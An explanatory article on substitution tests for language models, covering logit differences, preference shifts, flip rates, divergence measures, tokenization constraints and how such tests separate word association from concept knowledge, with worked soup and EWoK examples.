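# How replacing one concept word changes a language model's next-token preferences

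## How a substitution test works

A substitution test measures how much a language model's prediction of the next word depends on one particular word in the text before it. The experimenter writes a prompt and records the probabilities the model gives two possible next words. The experimenter then replaces one word of the prompt with a related one (hot with cold, nurse with man) and records the two probabilities again. The result is the change in these probabilities. Researchers use such tests to study how models handle meaning, to look for bias, and to prepare experiments on a model's internal workings. The method did not originate in a single paper, and the fields that use it have different names for its parts.

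### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a hypothetical model that takes the text "so long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. Models that work from left to right, predicting each word only from the text before it, are called causal or autoregressive models.

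A causal model reads left to right and makes no use of later words, so the swapped word must come before the position where the experimenter measures the prediction. For the same reason, everything the model computes for the words before the swap is identical in both runs. The computations first differ at the swapped word, and that difference then affects the prediction.

The units of prediction are tokens, which only roughly match words. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, in English often a whole common word together with the space in front of it. Less common words come out as two or more tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and for every one the model computes a raw score called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A standard function, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities: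 it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. With z_t for the logit of token t and x for the prompt:

P(t|x) = exp(z_t) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k

The next-token distribution is a set of probabilities that add up to one. *Logits in Causal Language Models*, a teaching notebook from Calvin University, shows students how to convert logits into these probabilities on a working model.

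### The continuation preference

A test usually concerns only two tokens out of that vocabulary, the candidates a and b. Their log-odds make up the continuation preference:

L(x) = log P(a|x) − log P(b|x)

With natural logarithms, L = 0 means the two candidates are equally probable, and L = 3 means a is about twenty times as probable as b. A negative value means b is more probable. "Preference" is only a name for this number and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

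The softmax formula makes L very easy to compute. Taking its logarithm gives log P(a|x) = z_a − log Z, and likewise log P(b|x) = z_b − log Z. The normalising term log Z is the same in both lines because both candidates compete in the same distribution. Subtracting one line from the other removes it:

L(x) = z_a − z_b

The continuation preference is the difference between two tokens' logits, so the logits of other tokens don't affect it. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of a sentence about pouring milk into a container, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely next tokens. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change the choice between them, but a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it.

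Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the probability of one candidate with the logit difference between two as measures for activation patching, a technique that copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They favored the logit difference. If some part of the model raises the logits of all personal names equally, the probability of any one name may rise, but the difference between two names stays the same, which makes it more useful for studying the choice between them. Probability is also limited because it cannot fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03 after the swap, so nothing could lower it by more than 0.03. The logit difference revealed a component that worked against the right answer, which the probability measure had missed.

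### The preference shift

Let x' be the prompt after the substitution, with every other word unchanged. The preference shift is

S = L(x) − L(x')

A positive S means that the substitution moved the odds towards b. If L(x) and L(x') have opposite signs, the substitution has caused a preference flip, meaning that the other candidate is now more probable.

In this example, the prompt is "The soup is hot. Before eating it, let it", candidate a is "cool", and candidate b is "warm". The probabilities in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

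| Word in the prompt | P(cool) | P(warm) | L | S, against "hot" | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 | | |
| cold | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 4.4 | yes |
| warm | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 0.7 | no |

With "hot" in the prompt, "cool" is twenty times as probable as "warm". Replacing "hot" with "cold" makes "warm" four times as probable as "cool". The odds of "cool" against "warm" therefore fall by a factor of 80, and the shift is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 4.4. Replacing "hot" with "warm" only halves the odds, a shift of 0.7, so "cool" is still ten times as probable as "warm".

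Whether a flip occurs depends on both the starting point and the shift. If L starts at 3.00, only a shift of more than 3 reverses the order. If the original prompt had left the candidates nearly level, say at L = 0.5, the small shift of 0.7 would have been enough. A count of flips therefore reflects both how lopsided the original preference was and how strongly the swapped word affects it.

The measured shift also depends as much on the candidate words as on the swap. Soup can "sit" or "rest" at any temperature, so changing "hot" to "cold" might barely affect a model's preference between those two words, even if its other predictions about hot and cold soup differ greatly. How much a measured shift shows about the meaning of the swapped words is a separate question.

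*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls S the total effect of the input. It reverses the order of both the log-odds and the subtraction, but the two reversals cancel, so the value is the same. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) scores interventions inside a model with a log odds-ratio of the same form, except that the second term comes from a model with an altered internal state instead of an altered prompt.

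### Flip rates and divergences

A test with many prompts needs a summary. The average shift is one, provided that a always stands for the candidate that fits the original prompt; with the labels assigned at random, positive and negative shifts would cancel. The flip rate is another. *iFlip* (2026) gives the formula for classifiers, as the share of items whose predicted label changes after an edit:

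flip rate = (1/N) × (number of items i for which M(x_i) ≠ M(x'_i))

Here N is the number of items and M(x) is the model's answer to x, which in a substitution test is the more probable candidate. The measure is easy to understand, but it leaves out changes in probability that don't change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change in the output but doesn't affect the flip rate. Swapping "hot" for "warm" in the soup prompt would also count as zero.

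A flip can also matter more or less than its single token suggests, and a substitution test that stops at the next token does not measure what follows. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment on school mathematics problems that blanked out the model's stored record of one seemingly inert word in the prompt. In 54.7% of cases, the new response first differed from the old one at an ordinary word rather than a number, logical term or name. Even so, the reasoning changed in substance in 29.4% of the responses, and the final answer changed in 23.0%.

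Other measures take in more of the distribution than two candidates. With P for the distribution after the original prompt and Q for the one after the substitution, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log( P(t) / Q(t) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on which distribution comes first. For the soup example, we can treat every token other than "cool" and "warm" as a single third outcome, with probability 0.58 after "hot" and 0.75 after "cold". The divergence is then 0.64 from "hot" to "cold", 0.55 from "cold" to "hot", and only 0.02 from "hot" to "warm".

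The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the dependence on order. It compares P and Q each with their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and takes the mean of the two results:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, it always lies between 0 and 1. For the same simplified soup figures, it is 0.18 for "cold" and slightly under 0.01 for "warm".

These divergences are closely related to the preference shift. A derivation by Xu implies that, for small changes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is approximately half of a sum over all pairs of tokens, where each pair contributes the square of its preference shift multiplied by the probabilities of both tokens. Pairs of improbable tokens therefore contribute very little, and the squaring removes the direction of the change. In the swap of "hot" for "warm", about nine tenths of the divergence comes from "cool" becoming less likely relative to the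 rest of the vocabulary, and less than a tenth comes from the shift between "cool" and "warm", the pair being tested. A large divergence shows that the prediction changed, but the signed shift is needed to determine which token in the chosen pair gained relative to the other.

Yang and colleagues computed both divergences for each item over the possible answers and found that they detected small effects far better than flip rates did. They used regression to recover the direction of the effects, and compared each targeted edit with a paraphrase of matched length as a control. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) keeps more detail by recording how the logit of every token in the vocabulary changes when one named entity replaces another. Before comparing two such lists of changes, the procedure subtracts each list's average, which removes the part that all tokens share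 and that has no effect on the probabilities.

### Why experimenters want single tokens

Most tests require each swapped word and each candidate to be a single token. Single-token candidates are easier to compare because each has one logit, so L is a single subtraction. The probability of a three-token candidate is the product of three conditional probabilities, each from a separate prediction step. Longer candidates then tend to score lower because they have more factors below one, and the experimenter must decide whether and how to correct for length. Reading only the first token of each candidate avoids the multiplication, but it can't distinguish candidates that begin with the same token.

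The swapped words need to have the same number of tokens so that the two versions of the prompt align. The fifth token of one then corresponds to the fifth token of the other, and the model's internal states can be compared position by position. Swaps can be longer than one token if the lengths match. For example, Zhang and Nanda replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in prompts about where a landmark is, provided both names have the same number of tokens.

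Errors in token positions can distort results and be hard to notice. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined the released code of *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, and found that it passed the token positions of the two sentences in the wrong order. This had no effect on ten tasks, because the two sentences had the same number of tokens up to the end of the part under study. On the other 19, it sent the intervention to a wrong token in 12% to 100% of the training pairs. The simplest method tested relies on the average difference between two groups of internal states. Correcting the order raised its median score from between 0.58 and 0.78 of what copying the entire state achieves to between 0.96 and 0.98.

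The single-token rule can exclude long or rare words because of how tokenizers are built. The usual procedure is byte-pair encoding, which, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *Tokenization*, Sennrich and colleagues introduced in 2016 and GPT-2 made popular. The program splits a large body of text before every space and breaks the pieces into characters. It then counts all neighbouring pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Short, frequent words become whole tokens early, but long or rare ones may remain split into several tokens.

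A test set built under this rule therefore favours short, common words. "Hot" and "cold" are likely to qualify, while "lukewarm" or "scalding" may drop out, even though the experimenter may want to test such finer shades of meaning. The items also depend on the tokenizer, so a pair that qualifies for one model can fail for another. Some token boundaries look arbitrary. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the number 127 is one token and 677 is two. The rule is more restrictive outside English. Jurafsky and Martin show that the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia).

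The single-token rule leaves less material, which can weaken the statistics. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* used 64 replacements across ten kinds of relation in its single-token sample and 184 across 46 kinds in its multi-token sample. Some comparisons that were clear in the larger sample were inconclusive in the smaller one. The smaller sample also came from a single dataset, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

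### The contrasts under test

The semantic contrast is the difference in meaning between the two swapped words. Five kinds recur in this research, and the prompts below are constructed examples of each.

| Contrast | Substitution | Prompt before the substitution | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | hot → cold | The soup is hot. Before eating it, let it | cool / warm |
| Synonyms | difficult → hard | The exam was difficult, and most students | failed / passed |
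| Members of one category | France → Italy | The capital of France is | Paris / Rome |
| Category and member | bird → penguin | The bird reached the edge of the ice and began to | fly / swim |
| Stereotype-linked words | nurse → professor | The nurse said that | she / he |

The expected results differ by row. A model that treats "difficult" and "hard" alike should show a shift near zero, so any shift that remains is worth examining. Swapping France and Italy should produce a flip, since each prompt has its own correct answer. The nurse and professor prompts have no correct answer because neither word specifies a person's sex, so a shift reflects an association. Replacing "nurse" with "man" would be a different test, because "man" does determine the pronoun.

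Linguists have long held that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This idea, the distributional hypothesis, helps explain why a program trained only to predict text responds to such contrasts. Jurafsky and Martin apply it to "hard" and "difficult", which both occur near mentions of steep hills and decisions. They also suggest what a model could learn from ordinary sentences. A list of roses, dahlias and peonies could teach it that these are flowers, and a sentence about a room that "wasn't just big" could teach it that "enormous" is further along the same scale. Many sentences in which a professor is "he" could teach it to link professors with men.

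### Minimal pairs and the commutation test

The logic of the method is much older than language models. Linguists show that English distinguishes the sounds *p* and *b* by pointing to "pat" and "bat", which differ only in that sound and have different meanings. Two forms that differ only in the element being tested are called a minimal pair. Structuralist linguists extended the procedure from sounds to signs in general with the commutation test, in which an analyst replaces one element, keeps the rest, and checks whether the meaning changes. Trying both synonyms and opposites in the same slot helps gauge how much the original word contributed, as "warm" and "cold" do in the soup prompt.

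The American linguist Zellig Harris wanted to analyse language from observed text alone, without judgements of meaning. Mickus (2024), in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, illustrates Harris's approach with a sentence stating which day an office is open. Across a large collection of text, only the days of the week appear in the day's position, so they form a substitution set. Sentences that differ only in the day then count as equivalent, and "university" and "library" can form another set because both appear in sentences saying they are closed on some day. Structuralists call the alternative words for one position a paradigm. Mickus argues that a language model's output is a paradigm with degrees of membership, since the model assigns every word a probability of filling the position. On this view, a substitution test involves two paradigms. "Hot" and "cold" are alternatives for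 a position early in the prompt, "cool" and "warm" are alternatives for the position at its end, and the shift in the model's probabilities measures how much the first choice affects the second.

Researchers first used minimal pairs to test neural language models on grammar. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) traces the comparison of single-token probabilities, such as those of the correct and incorrect verb forms in a long sentence, to 2016 work by Tal Linzen and colleagues. Later collections of sentence pairs included SyntaxGym, in which one sentence of a pair can be ungrammatical. Arora and colleagues converted most of SyntaxGym into the format that substitution tests now share, in which two grammatical prompts each have their own expected next token. For example, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near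 the senators" by "are". All the other words stay the same, including the distracting "senators".

A substitution test can cover more than grammar. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the prompt "John walked because", with "he" and "she" as the candidates. To favor the pronoun that fits, a model must have learned something about who is usually called John.

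## What a difference in probability can show

The preference shift compares two candidates across two prompts, so it involves four complete strings. In the soup example, the strings describe hot soup left to cool, hot soup left to warm, cold soup left to cool, and cold soup left to warm. Rewriting the shift in terms of these strings shows which influences cancel and which remain.

### The shift as an interaction

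The probability of a whole string equals the probability of the prompt times the probability of the candidate after that prompt: P(xa) = P(x) × P(a|x). The difference log P(xa) − log P(xb) therefore equals log P(a|x) − log P(b|x), because log P(x) occurs in both terms and drops out. That difference is L(x). Doing the same for x' and subtracting gives

S = log P(xa) − log P(xb) − log P(x'a) + log P(x'b)

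Statisticians call a quantity of this form an interaction. It is nonzero only when the swapped word's effect on the log-probability depends on the candidate.

Suppose a model gives the "hot" prompt three times the probability of the "cold" prompt, because people write about hot soup more often. That adds log 3 to the first two terms, but they have opposite signs, so the additions cancel and S stays at 4.4. "Cool" may also be a more common word than "warm". If its frequency doubles the odds of "cool" after both prompts, L(x) rises from 3.00 to 3.69 and L(x') rises from −1.39 to −0.69. S again stays at 4.4 because both rise by the same amount. Word frequency can therefore create or prevent a flip without changing the shift.

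This works only for influences that are equally strong in both versions. If "let it cool" is a stock phrase in recipes for hot dishes, "cool" gains after "hot" and not after "cold", and the gain stays in S. The usual measure of such a link is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x; a) = log( P(a|x) / P(a) )

Here P(a) is the candidate's probability when the prompt is left out of account. Since P(a) and P(b) cancel, the shift is also equal to

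S = PMI(x; a) − PMI(x; b) − PMI(x'; a) + PMI(x'; b)

In this statistical sense, the shift consists entirely of association. The difficulty is that association can have more than one source.

### Association or concept

A program could produce a large shift from word counts alone. For example, it might store only how often two words occur in the same passage, with France occurring 900 times with Paris and 100 times with Rome, and Italy 100 times with Paris and 900 times with Rome. If it chooses in proportion to these counts, the odds of "Paris" over "Rome" are 9 to 1 after "The capital of France is" and 1 to 9 after "The capital of Italy is". The shift is log 81, about 4.4, and the preferred word flips. But the program has no information about capitals, and it would prefer "Paris" just as strongly after "Of the two cities, the one outside France is".

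This matters for opposites and category membership, where the experimenter usually wants to know whether the model has learned something more general than an association. It doesn't matter for stereotype-linked words such as "nurse" and "professor", because those tests are meant to detect associations.

The two explanations are also hard to distinguish in a trained model, because the model may learn concepts from counts. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) note that a model could learn that actors win awards more often than battles because "actor" occurs more often with "award". Some of their test items rule out the simplest form of association. "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" contain the same words, so a table of counts gives them the same score. Kauf and colleagues tested three models of 7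 billion parameters (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The models gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability in 71% to 82% of these pairs, where guessing would get 50%. When the reversal made the event impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", accuracy was 93% to 97%.

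So simple co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation, but a subtler association could be, for instance if "nanny" tends to come before verbs of teaching and "boy" after them. The models were less accurate with unlikely events than with impossible ones, as would be expected if they relied partly on such patterns, though unlikely events are also harder to judge.

Concept knowledge should also carry over between related words. A model that rates it plausible for a kid to like marmalade should give compatible ratings when broader or narrower terms replace "kid" or "marmalade". Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that systems built on language models were inconsistent across such hierarchies. The experiments first appeared in 2021 and used models such as RoBERTa, so they are weak evidence about current models. The design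 is still useful because a single large shift in probability is little evidence of whether the model would treat related words the same way. Distinguishing association from meaning as explanations requires sets of related prompts, preferably including some where the two predict opposite answers.

### Message and form

Linguists ran into a related problem when they used probability to study grammar. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but hardly anyone would have had a reason to write it, so its probability was low. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out what string probabilities can still show. In their framework a string has two hidden causes, the message the writer wants to express and whether the writer expresses it grammatically. With m for the message and g for grammaticality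 (1 for a grammatical realisation, 0 for an error),

P(s) = sum over all m and g of P(s|m, g) × P(g|m) × P(m)

They then make some simplifying assumptions. Each message has exactly one grammatical string. Errors are rare, with a small probability ε that is about the same for every message, and an error usually leaves the string close to the correct one. For a grammatical string s, nearly all the probability then comes from its own message:

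log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

A string s' with one error most likely comes from the same message plus a slip. If K different slips are possible,

log P(s') ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

When two sentences share a message and only one contains an error, subtracting one log probability from the other removes the message's contribution and leaves only the effect of the error. This is the formal argument for minimal pairs, but the comparison can fail when the two messages aren't equally probable. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues explain that people on Earth mostly write about one moon, so a more probable message can outweigh an error.

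They derived three predictions. Within minimal pairs, the log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message. The difference in log-probability within a pair should also track the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. Finally, if all the sentences are pooled without regard to pairing, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, because their messages vary so much.

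The tests used about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The English models were GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, and the Chinese models were a GPT-2 and a Llama-3 model trained on Chinese text. The results largely matched the predictions. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened as the sentences grew further apart in meaning. Human ratings also correlated with the probability differences in both languages. As predicted, this correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly so in Chinese.

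For the pooled sentences, Hu and colleagues measured the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 would mean no separation. It never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. In direct pair comparisons, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. On this analysis, even a model with grammatical knowledge should show poor separation, which critics of probability-based tests had taken as a sign that models lack that knowledge.

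### When the substitution changes the message

A concept substitution breaks the condition that makes a grammatical minimal pair work. "Hot" and "cold" express different messages on purpose. All four strings in the soup example are grammatical, so there are no error costs, and the approximation of Hu and colleagues reduces the shift to

S ≈ log P(m_xa) − log P(m_xb) − log P(m_x'a) + log P(m_x'b)

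where m_xa is the message of prompt x with ending a, and so on. What a grammar test tries to hold constant is now the entire measurement. The interaction still removes how often people write about hot soup in general and how often they write about cooling in general. It keeps the extent to which the two go together in what people choose to write.

Text is an imperfect guide to what is true or likely, because writers tend to report what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Kauf and colleagues mention this tendency, known as reporter bias. A familiar fact about a concept may therefore appear rarely in text and produce only a small shift. The framework also can't be used to decide between association and concept knowledge. It describes where the probabilities of text come from, and any model that approximates those probabilities well will reproduce S, regardless of how it works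 internally.

Grammar can still affect the shift. When "woman" replaces "man" in "The man hurt", with "himself" and "herself" as the candidates, two of the four strings contain an error under the framework, and each error adds a penalty to the shift. If ε/K were one in a thousand, the two penalties would total about 13.8, three times the shift for hot and cold soup. Swapping "nurse" for "professor" before "she" or "he" adds no such penalty, so a larger shift for "man" and "woman" would not show that the model represents that contrast more strongly.

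### One meaning, several wordings

Experimenters usually want to compare meanings, but a language model assigns probability to particular wordings, so a correct answer can lose probability to other wordings of the same idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which is not among the options. A wrong option such as "puddle" can then have a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

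Their remedy, a version of PMI, divides each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase typical of the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science set.

A preference shift needs no such correction. The divisor depends only on the candidate, so it is the same for both versions of the prompt and cancels. The general rarity of "U.S. of A." would distort L but not S. Holtzman and colleagues showed the same principle by reversing the order of question and answer. When the model was given that a bar had closed, the reasons "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20. When the reason came first and they measured the probability of a fixed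 ending about the bar closing, the ending had a log-probability of about −12 with either reason.

Competition from other words does not cancel if it changes with the swapped word. In the soup example, "warm" has a probability of 0.20 after "cold". Suppose "heat" also has a probability of 0.20 after "cold" but almost none after "hot". Counting both words as one meaning doubles the odds of warming over cooling in the "cold" version only, so the shift grows from 4.4 to 5.1. A test that counts only "warm" therefore understates the change in meaning here, though with other wordings it could just as easily overstate it.

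Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that competition from synonyms can't change the order of the top two options if the gap between them is larger than the probability left for all other strings. For example, if the leading option has 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, that option would reach only 0.45, still below 0.55.

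Ordinary substitution prompts rarely meet this condition. After "hot", the two soup candidates differ by 0.38 and leave 0.58 for everything else, so the bound doesn't rule out an effect from competition. Many more prompts meet the condition when they list the options. With the options listed and two worked examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers of instruction-tuned models. But listing the options lowered accuracy for some base models. It also changes the test, because the model has to answer a question instead of continuing a text.

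Next-token probabilities can't distinguish two meanings expressed by the same token. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) points out that when "he" could refer to either John or Bill, P(he) is the probability of the same next token on both readings, so the experimenter has to ask the model which man "he" refers to.

### Reading probabilities or asking for a judgement

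Asking a model about its predictions is often easier than reading its probabilities, and for many commercial models it is the only option. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tests whether the two methods give the same results. For example, the direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompting method quotes those words, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the question. If a model had perfect access to its own predictions, both methods would give identical numbers.

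Hu and Levy ran four experiments on three Flan-T5 models and three models of the GPT-3 family. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging the grammar of sentences shown singly or in pairs. The word-choice experiment is the closest to a substitution test. Each of its 395 items offered two endings, such as "The archer released the" followed by "arrow" or "interview", and they computed the log-odds of the two words directly and after three kinds of question.

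Direct probabilities did as well as the prompts or better in nearly every case. The one clear exception was GPT-3.5's comparison of Chinese sentences, where direct probabilities reached an accuracy of about 0.6 and the prompts about 0.8. The two sets of log-odds agreed less as the question became less like plain next-word prediction. A failure on a prompted question is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, since the model must also interpret the question and put its answer in the required form.

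Kauf and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on the base and instruction-tuned versions of their three models and also asked the models explicitly about plausibility. Mistral's results on the reversed-role sentences show how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

| Method | Chance | Base Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
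| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Yes or no, with plausibility defined | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the best prompt scored 0.84, compared with 0.73 for sentence probability. Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every prompt. Sentence probability worked for all six models, and instruction tuning mostly left its results unchanged, apart from a significant drop for Mistral on these sentences. An experimenter who had tried only prompts would have concluded that two of the three model families have almost no knowledge of which events are plausible.

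### Current instruction-tuned models

Researchers still cite the 2023 result as a reason to use probabilities, for example in *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026). Newer evidence suggests the advice applies less widely. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested how 17 instruction-tuned models handle emphasis. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 600 million to 35 billion parameters. If Mary gave her teacher one book and her friend another, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The test used 282 such pairs, each in eight styles of emphasis, such as capitals and bold type. To measure probabilities, Pasternak put the background in the user's message and scored each sentence as the assistant's reply.

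Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences gave above-chance accuracy in all 17 models, and in the small ones it was more accurate than prompting. In the three largest Gemma 4 models, however, asking which sentence fits better was much more accurate. Pasternak argues that models seldom write emphasis unprompted, so every emphasised sentence has a low probability and noise obscures the difference between the two. A follow-up experiment replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which no model would normally write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but proportionally more for probabilities, which supports this explanation.

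This objection has less force for most concept substitutions, which use ordinary words in ordinary sentences. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is harder to dismiss because it concerns scalar inferences, such as inferring "not all" from "some", which depend on the same kind of graded contrast as "warm" and "hot". Direct probabilities were less accurate than prompts in nearly all models and settings, and the two methods' accuracy scores were only weakly correlated, typically at about 0.10 to 0.25. One possible reason is that writers leave such inferences unsaid, so they seldom appear as continuations in a model's training text.

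For a current model, then, neither method can replace the other. Probabilities are the direct measure of how a substitution affects the next word, which is what S is about. A null result from either method alone is weak evidence that the model cannot use the contrast at all.

### From two candidates to a scale

Comparing two candidates treats a contrast as either-or, although "warm", "hot" and "scalding" differ by degree. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses the points of a rating scale as the candidates. The prompt describes the scale and stops just before the rating, and the experimenter measures the surprisal (negative log-probability) of each number. These values form a curve when plotted from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 9, and its lowest point is the model's preferred rating.

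The spread of the probabilities adds a measure of uncertainty, the entropy:

H = − sum over all scale points k of P(k) × log P(k)

Five equally probable ratings have an entropy of 2.32 bits, while ratings with probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10 have 1.07 bits. Katz tried the method on four tasks, including recognising figurative language and statements about causes. The curves had clear low points near the expected ratings, and entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items.

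A substitution version could ask the model to rate the soup's temperature from 1 (very cold) to 5 (very hot), and swap the adjective earlier in the prompt. The difference in surprisal between any two ratings is a continuation preference, so the algebra of the four strings applies to every pair of ratings. If a model generally tends to favour the digit 3, that bias cancels between the two versions. But the model still has to make a judgement and understand the scale. When Kauf and colleagues had instruction-tuned Mistral generate ratings from 1 to 7, the ratings ordered 61% of the reversed-role pairs correctly, while the probabilities of the sentences themselves ordered 73% correctly.

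## Sentence pairs that test knowledge of concepts

Word association alone can cause a large preference shift, so to test knowledge of concepts, researchers build sets of sentences in which association gives little help or favours the wrong answer. The candidate continuations are often whole phrases instead of single tokens, but the same algebra applies to their preferences and shifts.

### Impossible and unlikely events

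Kauf and colleagues used simple sentence pairs in which the words stay the same but the roles are reversed. The models they tested identified the sensible order much more reliably when the reversal was impossible than when it was only unlikely, such as a boy tutoring a nanny. The subtitle of their 2023 article on event knowledge had already mentioned this gap.

One likely reason for the gap is that rejecting impossible events requires only a coarse distinction. Rejecting "The laptop bought the teacher" requires only the knowledge that people buy things and objects don't. Nannies and boys are both people, so that case requires knowledge of which one usually teaches the other. Reporting bias may add to the difficulty, since unlikely events, unlike impossible ones, sometimes happen.

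In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) point out that a model could pass a reversal test without being able to use the same knowledge anywhere else. "The fox chased the rabbit" is a more common sentence than "The rabbit chased the fox", so a model could give it a higher probability because it appeared many times in training. They instead put the same sentence after two different contexts, so that it makes sense after only one of them.

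### Two contexts for two targets

EWoK tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world. One of its items has two contexts, C1 and C2, and two target sentences, T1 and T2:

- C1: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- C2: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
- T1: The piano is right of Ali.
- T2: The piano is left of Ali.

If Ali faces the piano and turns left, the piano ends up on Ali's right. T1 therefore fits C1, and T2 fits C2. A model gets the item fully right if each target is more probable in its own context:

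P(T1|C1) > P(T1|C2) and P(T2|C2) > P(T2|C1)

Each inequality compares the probability of the same target in two contexts. Suppose a model gives T1 twice the probability of T2 whatever Ali does, perhaps because "right" is a more common word than "left". In a test with only C1, T1 would get the higher probability even if the model didn't use the turn. In EWoK, the doubling affects both sides of the first inequality and neither side of the second, so it can't change the result of either.

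An item earns one point if both inequalities hold and half a point if only one does. A program that always picks the first context gets T1 right and T2 wrong, which earns 0.5. Guessing also earns 0.5 on average.

In the piano item, "left" in the context makes "right" the correct word in the target, so word association favors the wrong answer. A model that tended to repeat recent words would fail both inequalities. Other items lack this safeguard. In one template, someone is polite or rude towards another person, and the targets differ in whether they are "respecting" or "insulting" that person. "Polite" probably appears with "respecting" far more often than with "insulting" in ordinary text, so a model could pass by association.

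### The scoring rule and the preference shift

In logarithms, each EWoK inequality requires a difference to be positive:

d1 = log P(T1|C1) − log P(T1|C2)

d2 = log P(T2|C2) − log P(T2|C1)

The preference shift uses the same four terms. With C1 as the original prompt, C2 as the altered one, and T1 and T2 as candidates a and b, regrouping them gives

S = d1 + d2

If both differences are positive, their sum is positive too, so a fully correct item always has a positive shift. An item with a positive shift isn't always fully correct, because a large d1 can outweigh a negative d2. A flip depends on which of the two targets is more probable within each context, a comparison that is not part of the EWoK rule. The probabilities in this table are invented, and much higher than real sentence probabilities, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

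| T1 after C1 | T2 after C1 | T1 after C2 | T2 after C2 | Both inequalities hold | S | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | yes | 2.8 | yes |
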